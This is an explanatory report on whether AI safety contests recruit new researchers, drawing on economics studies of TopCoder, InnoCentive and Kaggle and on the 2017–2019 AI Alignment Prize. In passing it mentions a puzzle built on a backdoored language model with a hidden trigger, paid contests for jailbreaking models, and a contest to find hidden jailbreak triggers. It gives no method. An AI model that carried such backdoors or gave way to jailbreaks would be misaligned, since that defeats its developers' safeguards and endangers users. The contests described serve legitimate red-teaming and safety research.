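# Who enters AI safety contests, and whether the contests recruit researchers

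## What AI safety contests are and how to tell whether they recruit anyone

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them, they fail in unforeseen ways, or they pursue goals their developers never intended. In alignment, the best-known technical branch, researchers try to make a system's behaviour match what people want. Others look inside trained models to learn how they produce answers, test models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards for models that may not be trustworthy, or work on law and policy.

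An AI safety contest is an open call that ranks or judges entries on an AI safety problem and rewards the best with money or recognition. Anyone may enter, and entrants do the work before any reward is given. A fellowship, which is a funded programme of weeks or months with a mentor, selects people from a pool of applicants before they do the work. Individuals, non-profit groups and companies have run contests since at least 2017, often hoping for new people as well as new results. Gebauer's *Contest for better AGI safety plans*, a proposal for a prize on strategy, would seek out experts but keep entry open "to discover novel talent and ideas". There is some reason to hope that contests will attract new people. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, holds that breakthroughs in alignment will need ideas and tools from different fields, and people from those fields do not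 usually read AI safety job adverts.

### Four kinds of contest

Prizes for papers and ideas give entrants the most freedom. For the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, a small, privately funded contest, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) asked for technical, philosophical and strategic ideas posted publicly between 15 July and 31 December 2018. Each person could submit one entry, and the best would earn at least $5,000. Entrants chose their own topics, so the judges had no answer key and had to decide what counted as progress.

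Prizes for solving one stated problem reverse this, since the organisers choose the question. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* describes a $50,000 puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who put a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) into a language model and challenged the public to find the trigger. An answer to that puzzle is right or wrong. Other stated problems require a proposal or an argument, so experts have to read every entry, as they do for essays.

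In a hackathon, or sprint, teams spend a few days on a small research project, and judges rank the projects at the end. *An Exploratory Study on the Evidence of Hackathons' Role* (2023) argues that the format helps newcomers get started because the event has a fixed length and each team has a mentor. But the study concerns open-source software, where participants can keep contributing to the same project afterward, while a research field offers no such obvious next step.

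Scored contests on models or benchmarks use a test to rank entries. Some pay people to attack AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak models from leading AI companies. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Other contests score a method on data that the entrants cannot see. In both kinds, an unknown student's score counts for as much as a professor's, which is a large part of the attraction for people without credentials.

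Delaney thinks that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can check a solution easily, and when publicity adds to the value of the cash. Only the first condition is a reason for open entry, since a funder who already knew the best person for the job could pay that person directly. The second condition somewhat conflicts with open entry. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and thinks policy work is a poor fit for prizes altogether. Essays on these subjects need no computing power or laboratory, so the contests that outsiders need the fewest resources to enter also depend the most on judges' taste.

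### Newcomers, insiders and two hard cases

A newcomer is an entrant who had no paid work, funded training or publication in AI safety before entering. An insider had at least one of these. An unaffiliated entrant works for no research organisation at the time of entry. Organisers and commentators often confuse being unaffiliated with being a newcomer, but an insider can be unaffiliated and a newcomer can work for a research organisation.

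| | Works for a research organisation | Unaffiliated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer | Doctoral student in chemistry who tries alignment in the evenings | Software engineer at a first hackathon |
| Insider | Researcher at an AI safety institute | Independent writer whom the field has read for years |

The doctoral student is the harder of the two cases on the diagonal. A university pays the student to study something else, and the student has no record in AI safety on the day of entry, so the definition counts them as a newcomer. One real entrant came close to this description. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the last AI Alignment Prize winners, an earlier winner wrote of working out the winning idea in spare time, perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, alongside coursework and research on computational molecule design. The same person had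 first developed the idea for an application to CHAI, a research centre for AI safety at Berkeley, and then extended it as the final project for a statistics course. If this student had published nothing on alignment before, they would count as a newcomer despite already trying to enter the field. That label is right because it describes a record that an outsider can check, but it does not settle whether the contest brought the person in.

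The independent writer has no employer and perhaps no degree, but has written many essays that researchers in the field cite. This person is unaffiliated but still an insider. To classify such people correctly, the definition of publication should include signed work on a public forum, because a good deal of alignment research appears only on forums. Under this rule, a single serious post also makes the chemistry student an insider, so counts of newcomers will tend to be too low. It would be worse for an organiser to treat every independent winner as a discovery, because that would count as newcomers people whom everyone in the field already reads.

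A repeat winner is someone who wins in more than one round or more than one contest. Because of repeat winners, a series of contests can award many more prizes than it has winners. A repeat winner can count as a newcomer only for the first win, because an entry that its author has made public is a publication.

### Drawing in, showing and paying

A contest can recruit someone who would never otherwise have worked on AI safety, if they see the call, try the problem and stay. Work that would not exist without the contest is *additional*, as is a person who would not have entered the field without it, and it is easy to mistake additional work for an additional person. One participant in the discussion under the *Announcement* said that an essay on a research agenda would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have come much later. The prize may well deserve credit for the essay,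 but it can hardly have recruited the author, who already had a research agenda to write about. Delaney also points out that some people are too poor or too cautious to work for months on the chance of a reward, which suggests that large, slow prizes mostly attract people who already have the means to spend that time.

A contest can also test fit, since a short piece of real work shows a person, or an employer, whether that person suits the field. *Competition Report* (2024), an account of a contest to find hidden jailbreak triggers in language models, concludes that competitions let young researchers "showcase their skills" but may not contribute much to frontier research. Such a contest could still be useful for hiring. The chemistry student who had already decided to switch fields doesn't need to be persuaded, but does need an employer to notice them, and being noticed sooner saves some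 months of searching.

Finally, a contest can pay people who would have done the work anyway. One commenter under the *Announcement* thought this was a waste, complaining that the winners were mostly established people who needed no prompting. Another replied that rewarding established researchers teaches everyone else that good work earns money, and that promising outsiders will put in the effort once they trust the money to keep coming, which might take more than a year. Entries to later rounds could in principle settle the matter. New people should enter if the second commenter is right, but not if strong winners put them off (the discouragement effect, a fall in entry or effort when people expect much stronger rivals). Some organisers would deliberately pay for finished work. Gebauer suggests prizes for recently published work so that researchers do not hold results back until the contest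 opens. This rule is sensible, but it means that some of the money will go to people the contest did not recruit.

### Why a winner's later job proves little

Gebauer, arguing for a new contest, names three people whom earlier contests identified as new talent. Lists like this are the most common evidence that contests recruit. But even if everyone on such a list now works in AI safety, the list doesn't show whether the contest drew them into the field, brought them to an employer's attention, or gave prize money to people who would have entered the field anyway.

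The main difficulty in telling whether contests recruit anyone is the selection effect, which occurs when entrants already differed from other people before the contest and observers mistake that difference for its result. People who give up a weekend or a summer to an alignment problem are unusually likely to end up working on alignment even without the contest. Training programmes have the same difficulty. The post *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist, repeats a warning from Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that the camp, which forms aspiring researchers into project teams, attracts people who already care about the subject, so those who became much more active afterwards may not have needed it. Contests then select a second time, because judges pick the most able entrants. A comparison of winners with losers will therefore favour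 the winners even if the prize did nothing for them.

Successes are also easier to find. A search on AI safety will turn up the staff page and papers of a former entrant who joined a safety laboratory, but not those of one who went back to chemistry. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a survey by the funder Coefficient Giving of staff at AI companies and key organisations in the field, along with promising people early in their careers. In 2023, 60% of respondents put a programme or organisation that the funder's team was supporting among the top four influences on their careers. That is decent evidence that people in the field pass through such programmes, but it cannot show how likely an entrant is to join the field, because the survey mostly missed those who tried and left.

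Surveys of entrants avoid that problem only if the entrants reply. Suppose 200 people enter a contest, 80 answer a follow-up survey, and 12 of those 80 now work in AI safety. The organiser can report that 15% of respondents work in the field, but if none of the 120 who did not reply do, the rate for all entrants is 6%. People with good news are probably more likely to reply, so the true rate may be closer to 6%, but readers cannot correct for this without knowing the response rate. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes, including Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and found that only two published a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. None published a comparison with people they had turned away.

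Most of these figures come from organisers, who need further grants and so have a reason to report success. Outside review helps, but even the most independent evidence in the group, Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, has ties to the camp. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and could comment on it before publication, and two directors of the firm that carried it out had attended the camp. The assessment discloses all this, and the audit found no other programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

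Former entrants can be sincere but wrong about whether they would have joined the field without a contest. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) checked answers of this kind using an experiment built around a business plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. He asked winners how their firms would have done had they lost, and asked the others how they would have done had they won. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Non-winners guessed fairly well how much it would have raised their chance of running a firm at all, but greatly overestimated how much it would have helped the firm grow. These findings may not carry over to alignment researchers, since a career change may be easier to judge than a firm's sales.

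### An invented example

In an invented example, 200 newcomers enter a contest that costs $50,000, and two years later 12 of them (6%) work in AI safety. That is about $4,167 for each new researcher, which seems cheap.

Suppose the organisers also traced people who registered for the contest and resembled the entrants on paper but never took part. Two years later, 4% of them work in the field. At that rate, 8 of the 200 entrants would be working in the field without the contest, so the contest accounts for about 4 people, at $12,500 each.

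| Share who would have joined anyway | People the contest accounts for | Cost for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (no comparison) | 12 | $4,167 |
| 4% (registered, did not take part) | 4 | $12,500 |
| 5% | 2 | $25,000 |
| 6% | 0 | none to calculate |

The cost per recruit changes sharply in the table because the difference between the groups is so small. Raising the comparison rate by one percentage point doubles the cost, and there are good reasons to think that the true rate is above 4%. People who register and turn up are probably keener than those who register and stay at home. They may also have more free time, a teammate counting on them, or a firmer plan to change careers, all of which would help them enter the field without a contest. The organiser has entrants' projects and current addresses but only an old email for the no-shows, and so will miss some no-shows who found safety jobs,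 which makes the gap look wider. The two-year deadline also exaggerates the contest's effect, since someone who joined in year two because of the contest counts as a full recruit even if they would otherwise have joined in year three. Bringing someone into the field earlier is worth something, but less than adding a whole career.

A few of the people who did not take part may have joined the field because they read the contest's materials, so the 4% could include a little of the contest's own effect, and the comparison would then understate that effect. This bias seems unlikely to outweigh the difference in keenness. The result could also be due to luck. If the true rate were 4% for entrants too, about one contest in ten of this size would still end with 12 or more people in the field.

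The $50,000 also has to include every cost of the contest. In Gebauer's smallest budget, of roughly $50,000 to $75,000, prizes take only $15,000 to $25,000, and the rest goes on the organiser's pay, reviewing, publicity and a reserve. Dividing the prize money alone by the number of recruits would understate the cost per recruit about threefold. The 4 people in the example are additional researchers only if their jobs would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone worse. The audit of talent programmes stresses this condition, which none of the 17 had tested.

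Random assignment allows a better comparison. McKenzie (2015), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, followed applicants for three years after a national business plan competition in Nigeria assigned $36 million in grants at random. Because of the random assignment, later differences in survival, profits and employment can be attributed to winning. An AI safety contest could do the same on a small scale by drawing lots for its minor prizes among entries of similar quality. This would measure the effect of winning, but would miss anyone drawn in by the announcement alone. A hackathon with more applicants than places could measure the effect of taking part by drawing lots for the places.

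The audit proposes a cheaper method, regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a selection cut-off with people just below it, assuming the two groups hardly differ. A contest already has a cut-off in the judges' ranking, but it has too few people to compare. The audit warns that even most fellowships, with cohorts of 12 to 60, are too small to study alone and would have to pool their data. A prize with five winners has perhaps five narrow losers, and comparing two groups of five will not detect a difference of two percentage points.

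## Who enters and wins open contests: research from other fields

A single AI safety contest has too few entrants to show much about who enters contests and why. Other fields have far more data. Companies that run online contests keep records of everyone who looks at a problem, enters or wins, and economists and management researchers had studied such records for years before AI safety contests became common. Much of their work starts with whether contests are worth an entrant's time.

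### What an entrant can expect to earn

A person deciding whether to enter can compare what the contest offers with what the work costs:

expected payoff = (chance of winning × prize) + value of recognition and learning − cost of the work

The cost is mostly time, valued at whatever the entrant could otherwise earn.

Suppose ten equally able people compete for a single $5,000 prize, so each wins $500 on average. Someone who starts from nothing and spends four working weeks (160 hours) on an entry earns an average of about $3 an hour. Someone who already has a finished paper and needs two hours to submit it earns an average of $250 an hour. If both could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, entering leaves the first $4,300 worse off on average and the second $440 better off.

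Prizes for finished work therefore favour insiders. They are the people most likely to have a suitable paper, and an employer or a grant has often paid for it already, so the only remaining cost is submitting it. More entries from insiders do little to deter other insiders. If submitting costs $60, insiders with finished papers would still break even with about 83 entrants, by which point a newcomer would expect to win $60 for four weeks' work. This calculation also gives every entrant an equal chance, which overstates the newcomer's, since a paper that took a year is probably better than one that took a month.

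Recognition, by contrast, somewhat favours newcomers. A first win might help a newcomer get a job, while a well-known researcher gains little from another award. But recognition goes mainly to winners, so its value also has to be multiplied by the chance of winning. If a win brought a job forward by enough to be worth $20,000, a one in ten chance of winning would add $2,000, and the newcomer would still be $2,300 short. Learning would have to make up the difference, though everyone who does the work gets that benefit. An organiser who wants newcomers can also ask for less work. At $30 an hour, an expected $500 pays for about 17 hours, or roughly a weekend.

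Some contestants do weigh the expected return before entering. Wheeler, one of the winners of a competition to predict algal blooms, considers the number of competitors, the total prize money, his own skill and whether he has the time. He applied this rule to a blog's book review contest that offered $4,000 in prizes and had drawn 133 competitors the year before. The expected return was about $30, and he saw no reason to think he had an edge over the blog's other readers, so he judged the contest not worth entering unless one badly wanted to review a book.

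### More rivals and stronger rivals

Each extra entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning, and so their incentive to try hard. Economists therefore generally advised against open entry, and in some of their models the ideal number of competitors was two. Yet organisers kept opening contests to everyone. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tests one possible reason, that a larger field is more likely to contain one exceptional answer.

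The study used 9,661 contests on 645 problems at TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder gave the same problem to several groups of different sizes at once, so the researchers could compare performance on identical work. Scores fell across the whole range as the number of competitors rose, which is the discouragement effect, but the best score in the group fell less than the rest. On problems that drew on several areas of knowledge and had no standard method, effort fell less, and adding competitors raised the best score overall.

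The table uses invented numbers to show how both results can hold at once. It assumes that scores are spread evenly over a range and that discouragement cuts everyone's score by a tenth when the field grows from two entrants to ten.

| Type of problem | Range of scores | Expected best of 2 | Expected best of 10, after discouragement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar method | 60 to 70 | 66.7 | 62.2 |
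| No agreed method | 0 to 100 | 66.7 | 81.8 |

Alignment has no agreed method, so an organiser who only wants the best answer has good reason to admit everyone. An organiser who wants recruits should worry more about doing so, because the typical entrant tries less hard and does worse as the number of entrants grows, and most potential recruits are typical entrants.

Discouragement also depends on skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment. Most contestants did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which collects such trials, the least skilled hardly responded, and the drop in performance grew with ability until close to the top.

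The entry formula explains most of this pattern. Another rival barely affects a weak contestant, who has almost no chance anyway, but reduces the chance of someone in the middle. The formula alone doesn't explain how the strongest contestants respond. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* explains this in correcting an earlier theory that every contestant would cut effort. More entrants raise the best performance that a strong contestant can expect from the others, so the strong contestant may have to work harder to win.

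If AI safety contests work the same way, a large number of entrants will most discourage capable newcomers who could win but are far from certain to do so. These are probably the people organisers would most like to recruit. Established researchers may put in more effort when there are more entrants.

Rivalry seems to widen the gap between more and less skilled competitors. *When Rivalry Backfires (2025)* examined more than 4.6 million competitive encounters among 16,846 programmers, some of whom were matched by chance against people with whom they had a history of rivalry. Facing a rival improved performance on average, but the benefit went to more skilled programmers, and less skilled ones did worse. AI safety is a small field whose members read and criticise one another's work, so a series of prizes could easily create such rivalries among regular entrants.

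The best-known evidence on the effect of stronger rivals, rather than more rivals, comes from golf. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, then the dominant player. When Woods took part, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the tournament. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, Brown found no sign that the others took more risks and no statistically significant evidence that Woods intimidated them. She concluded that they tried less hard. The effect disappeared when Woods was playing badly, which fits that explanation.

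Later work has cast doubt on this result. Goerg and co-authors came close to Brown's estimates when they repeated her analysis, but could not rule out that a superstar had no effect on highly ranked competitors. They also found no reliable effect in their other settings, which included alpine skiing. Another reanalysis of the golf data attributed the result to the original study's design and found no superstar effect after adjusting it. The golf results are therefore not proof that famous entrants scare off newcomers. The TopCoder results are more trustworthy, but they concern how hard people tried after entering. These studies have no scores for people who saw a famous name and never entered, so they can't show whether discouragement caused the fall in entries to the AI Alignment Prize in its later rounds.

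### Outsiders who win

InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, posts research problems from other companies and pays for solutions. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 of these problems, from 26 firms in 10 countries. The firms' own scientists had been unable to solve most of them, in some cases for several years. Anyone could register, and up to 80,000 people had. Entrants did not know who else was working on a problem, and the firms judged solutions without knowing who had sent them.

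Of the 14,659 people who downloaded at least one full problem statement, 993 (about 7%) submitted a solution and 59 won. The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved. The average prize was $29,689 and the average problem drew about ten submissions. If solved problems paid the average prize, each submission had an expected value of roughly $900, or about $20 an hour for the 43 hours that entrants reported on average. That is much more than the $3 an hour in the example above, but still modest pay for a scientist. Problems with larger prizes drew fewer submissions, possibly because firms offered more for harder problems. Raising a prize may therefore also lead newcomers to think the problem is too hard for them.

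Jeppesen and Lakhani asked everyone who had submitted a solution how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Entrants' odds of winning rose by 3.3% for each step further from their expertise. In one case, a firm could not work out whether a pathology it had observed was a sign of toxicity, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her own field.

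This result has strongly influenced arguments for open contests, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. It is based on 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. About 64% of winners replied, compared with only 30% of the others. When the researchers removed people who had worked in teams, the result was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample. The effect per step is also small, and the average entrant scored 2.9, which is inside their own field but near its edge.

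The outsiders were highly trained too. About 65% of respondents held doctorates and another 19% had other advanced degrees. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against concluding that the most distant experts make the best solvers, because people chose their own problems, and those who felt their expertise was too far from a problem probably never entered. If AI safety contests follow InnoCentive, the newcomers who win will be people such as statisticians or mathematicians who see that a method they already know applies, and complete beginners will seldom win.

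Among InnoCentive's winners, 72.5% based their solution at least partly on earlier work, their own or others', and the losers did much the same. A newcomer can therefore share the insider's advantage of having done much of the work in advance, if a method from another field suits the problem. Effort still mattered a good deal. Winners reported spending about 112 hours on average, compared with 33 for everyone else.

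Of InnoCentive's winners, 87.5% won only once. Women made up 11% of those who submitted solutions and 15% of winners (9 of 59), and in the statistical analysis they were much more likely than men to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani think women's position on the margins of science may have given them fresh approaches, but they also say women may have entered only when they were confident of a good solution. Their data give some support to the second explanation, because women who had read a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution. An AI safety contest could likewise lose good entrants who underestimate their chances.

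The study measured who solved a problem, which is not evidence of recruitment. A crystallographer can solve a toxicology problem in a few weeks without intending to become a toxicologist.

### Hiring from data science competitions

Data science competitions, in which entrants build models to make predictions from data, are closer to recruitment because some employers run them to find staff. *Facebook achieves top data science hires with Kaggle*, a case study by Kaggle, the largest competition platform, describes contests that Facebook had run since 2012 to match particular job descriptions. In one, entrants predicted missing links in an anonymised social network. The first contest drew 3,550 entries in 35 days. The case study is marketing, but it shows that a large employer used the method more than once.

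Lipstein's *Life beyond the leaderboard* reviews what happened after competitions run by DrivenData, the company he co-founded, which has run them for more than a decade. The only hire he names is Aivin Solatorio, a data scientist from the Philippines who came fifth among 2,300 participants in a World Bank contest on predicting poverty. Solatorio won a bonus award for the best entrant from a list of 84 developing countries, and the bank's development data group hired him and still employed him seven years later. Lipstein also says that competitions help people in job interviews and with their current employers, but he gives no figure for how many participants or winners found work this way, so the review provides almost no evidence of how likely participants are to be hired.

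The bonus award is still worth copying. A plain ranking would have made Solatorio the fifth-best entrant, but the award recognized him as the best of a group that the World Bank wanted to hear from. An AI safety contest could similarly offer a prize for the best newcomer. Unlike the World Bank and Facebook, though, a donor who funds an essay prize usually has no jobs to offer.

Like Solatorio, most people who do well in these contests seem to have already worked in data science. SeeClickFix (2014), a company that had just held a Kaggle competition, cited an analysis that found more than 80% of Kaggle's top 100 performers had at least a master's degree. This figure would be more informative if we knew the share among all entrants, but it is consistent with the InnoCentive evidence that winners are well trained.

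People disagree about how much an employer can learn from a high rank. AE Studio's *The best data scientists will never win a Kaggle competition* points out that tiny margins separate the top entries and that a model's performance on new data varies by chance, so whoever built the 100th-best model may be about as good as the winner. The company, which has won a machine learning competition itself, also doubts that 200 hours climbing a leaderboard is the best use of a good data scientist's time. It accepts that people who do well may be excellent. On this view an employer should interview the top 100 and give little weight to their order. That advice may be out of date, because AI agents can now do some of the work. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes DrivenData's periodic tests of agents and reports that the agents are improving. As they improve, employers will learn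 less from a good score about the person who submitted it, unless the organiser also asks how they produced it.

### When nobody can check the answer

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the proposals, was sure that only an astronomical method could work. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. Jeppesen and Lakhani tell this story to show that outsiders can win, but it also shows that they need an objective measure of success. Parliament had defined success as accuracy to within a stated fraction of a degree, so Harrison's clock could meet the standard regardless of Newton's opinion.

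Jeppesen and Lakhani think an open contest can't solve problems without an objective way to judge solutions, and the other studies also depend on one. TopCoder's problems have objective scores, and golfers count strokes. A judge of alignment essays has nothing comparable. In the entry formula, this mostly affects the chance of winning. Insiders know better what the judges value and how they expect an argument to look, so a newcomer with an equally good idea is less likely to win. InnoCentive also hid its solvers' names, which is hard to do when entrants post their essays publicly and the judges have read their earlier work. For both reasons, outsiders will probably do worse in essay contests than they did on InnoCentive. InnoCentive is a better guide to contests in which a test decides the score.

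InnoCentive's firms could also refuse to pay, and they accepted no solution for 117 of the 166 problems. A contest that promises money to the best entry, as the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize did, will have a winner even if no entry makes much progress. Winning it shows that someone did better than the other entrants, so an employer would need to know who those entrants were to judge the winner.

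Companies usually post problems on InnoCentive after their own chemists have tried the obvious approaches without success. This leaves more room for outsiders such as physicists, and judges may favor solutions unlike those that have already failed. When the first alignment prizes began, few people had worked on alignment, and many ideas that would have been obvious to an insider were still untried. Insiders at the time therefore had an opportunity that chemists rarely had on InnoCentive.

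## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between November 2017 and January 2019 and rewarded ideas about alignment that people had posted online. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on the discussion forum LessWrong, organised it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, paid for the prizes and had the final say on the first round. No organisation backed the contest, so the organisers had no jobs to offer. Organisers, winners, losers and people who never entered discussed the contest publicly under each announcement, and their comments are some of the best evidence of how a small prize affects the people who hear about it.

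### Four rounds

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, offered $5,000 for new ideas about how to align AI systems smarter than humans. Entries could be of any length but had to appear online for the first time between 3 November and 31 December 2017. Teams could enter, and the organisers offered feedback on early entries so that people could improve them. They promised further prizes only if the first one succeeded.

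The announcement left some readers unsure who the prize was for. One, who did alignment research as a job, asked whether to enter or leave the contest to others, and the organisers replied that they certainly didn't want to exclude experts. Another wondered what chance anyone else had if professionals were entering, and suggested linking to examples of good work and publishing reading lists for people who had almost all the skills they needed.

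Many people without those skills entered anyway. One entrant began with a paper recommended in a talk as a starting point for people new to alignment, and sent in an early draft to ask whether it was on the right track. Another, "still reading and learning in the area", offered parenthood as a more persuasive metaphor for the problem. Someone revived a blog after four years without posting, and someone else hoped the entry would also interest people in their art. Other entrants were professionals, such as Caspar Oesterheld of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), who submitted a blog post and a draft paper on decision theory.

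The first round drew over 40 entries, which surprised the organisers, who tripled the prize money to $15,000 and named six winners (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018). The second round drew 37 entries, and the organisers again paid $15,000 instead of the planned $10,000. Entries then fell sharply, even though the third round also accepted anything posted since the start of the year and not already entered.

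| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Entries per month | Awards | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | about 21 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 15 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 16 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | 5 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 2 | 4 | $20,000 |

Entries per month fell by about 90% in a year. The total number of entries fell less sharply because the last round stayed open for more than twice as long as any other. The fourth round's limit of one entry per person may explain a little of the decline, but the first two rounds had already encouraged people to submit several ideas in a single entry.

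LessWrong's summary of the contest, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total paid as $50,000, but the sums it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The individual awards in the first, second and fourth rounds match those sums. The $50,000 total may leave out the third round, listed at $10,000.

### Who won

The organisers gave affiliations for the winners of the first two rounds but not the fourth. Alexander Turner described his award-winning work from the third round in the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the fourth round's results. The other third-round award almost certainly went to Vanessa Kosoy, for an essay on her research agenda that she had written with the prize in mind.

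| Round | Winner | Affiliation | Award | Earlier wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | $5,000 | 0 |
| 1 | Tobias Baumann | FRI | $2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI | $2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | John Maxwell | unaffiliated | $2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | Alex Mennen | unaffiliated | $2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | Caspar Oesterheld | FRI | $2,000 | 0 |
| 2 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | Australian National University (both), DeepMind (Everitt) | $5,000 | 0 |
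| 2 | Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | $4,000 | 1 |
| 2 | Stuart Armstrong | FHI | $3,000 | 0 |
| 2 | Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI | $2,000 | 1 |
| 2 | Alex Zhu | unaffiliated | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI in earlier rounds | share of $10,000 | 2 |
| 3 | Alexander Turner | student, by his own account | share of $10,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Alexander Turner | none given | $7,500 | 1 |
| 4 | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | none given | $7,500 | Garrabrant 2 |
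| 4 | Ryan Carey | none given | $2,500 | 0 |
| 4 | Wei Dai | none given | $2,500 | 0 |

MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Like FRI, both employed people to study the risks of advanced AI.

Fourteen people won. Garrabrant and Kosoy won three times each, and Turner won twice. The other eleven (79%) won once, a share not far below the 87.5% of InnoCentive's winners who did. But the three repeat winners won or shared 8 of the 17 awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000 in prize money. LessWrong's summary gives 6, 5, 2 and 4 as the numbers of people awarded, but these are numbers of awards, two of which were each shared by two people.

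In the first two rounds, three of the eleven awards went to unaffiliated people, who received $5,000 of the $30,000 (17%). MIRI's two winners received $13,000. Not all of the unaffiliated winners were new to the field. One of them, Mennen, told a reader that he remembered thinking of the idea behind one of his posts during AI Summer Fellows 2017, a training programme in alignment.

Maxwell, Zhu and Turner are the only winners who may have been newcomers. The rest worked for research organisations or, like Carey, Demski and Dai, had written on alignment before the prize existed. Maxwell and Zhu wouldn't count as newcomers either if they had posted even one serious piece on alignment before entering, which is quite likely for people who wrote on LessWrong. So at most three of the fourteen winners were newcomers, although many of the first entrants were.

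### Paying for a paper already under way

The largest award in the second round went to Everitt and Hutter's 67-page survey of the ways a learning system can come to pursue the wrong goal. The award started an argument. One reader questioned why a prize meant to encourage new work should go to a paper that its authors must have begun long before and that happened to come out in time.

Christiano replied that his long-term aim was a world in which people who do good work on alignment reliably have plenty of money. He argued that paying only for work the prize had caused would save money only in the sense that he, rather than a researcher, would have it. He also thought that under this rule every winner would need to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, and that the judges would find it very hard to tell whose claims were true. He already wished there were less social pressure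 of this kind.

Others supported him for different reasons. One compared the problem to forecasting. A forecaster who wants to be well calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, should still aim for the best overall score and fix poor calibration as one way to improve it. Similarly, a funder should reward the best output and not try to reward additional output directly. Another pointed out that if the prize was meant to raise the status of alignment work, it mattered that people trusted the judges to pick the most useful work, not whether the money had motivated the winners.

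The critics accepted that borderline cases were hard to judge but thought this one was far from borderline. An organiser asked how a rule might draw the line. The reply was that it would be better not to write one, because of Goodhart's law: once people are rewarded for meeting a measure, it stops measuring what it was supposed to. Garrabrant had won the first round with a post on this problem.

Christiano's first argument is a good one for a funder who wants alignment researchers to be paid, but it has little bearing on recruitment. Everitt already worked at DeepMind, so the award could hardly have brought him into the field. Christiano's second argument matters more, because almost everything known about the prize's effects comes from people who knew the organisers hoped to hear that it had made a difference.

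A commenter on the fourth round's results proposed splitting the contest into two prizes. One would be prestigious and honour the best work, regardless of who had funded it. The other would run continuously, pay out whenever an entry was good enough, and subtract any salary, grant or other prize the person had already received for the work. Judges can check whether someone has a salary far more easily than they can guess what that person would have done without a prize. The rule would still pay some unfunded people for work they would have done anyway, but most of the money would go to people for whom it might matter.

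The reader who predicted that rewarding insiders would attract outsiders after a year or more also wanted organisers to commit to future prizes in advance, so that people would spend six months on an idea in the expectation of a reward. The reader admitted that this would take a lot of money and trust. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize instead announced one round at a time and closed the contest after about 14 months. In comments on the final announcement, a doctoral student wrote of hoping to have more to submit later in the degree, and someone else who had missed the fourth deadline had been looking forward to the fifth. If the reader's theory is right, people like these were just starting to plan around the prize when it ended, but two people are too few to confirm the theory.

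### What people said the prize changed

The best-documented case of additional work is Garrabrant's. His winning post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, classifies the ways a proxy for a goal can fail when someone optimises for it. He sent it to Mowshowitz and Slepnev with a note thanking them for motivating him to write something he had been putting off. He also pointed the judges to an earlier version, which he said had one fewer category, fewer examples, no names for the categories and nothing on how to limit the damage.

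After Garrabrant won, a reader asked whether the entries would have appeared without the prize. He answered, in the discussion after the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, that his post had been about 20% written for months and would probably have stayed unfinished. He thought writing it had "jump started" him into writing publicly and had caused his later posts. He entered four of those in the second round and won $4,000. Another researcher worked with him to turn the taxonomy into a paper. If he was right, the first prize of $5,000 led to several pieces of work, and the second partly paid for posts the first had caused.

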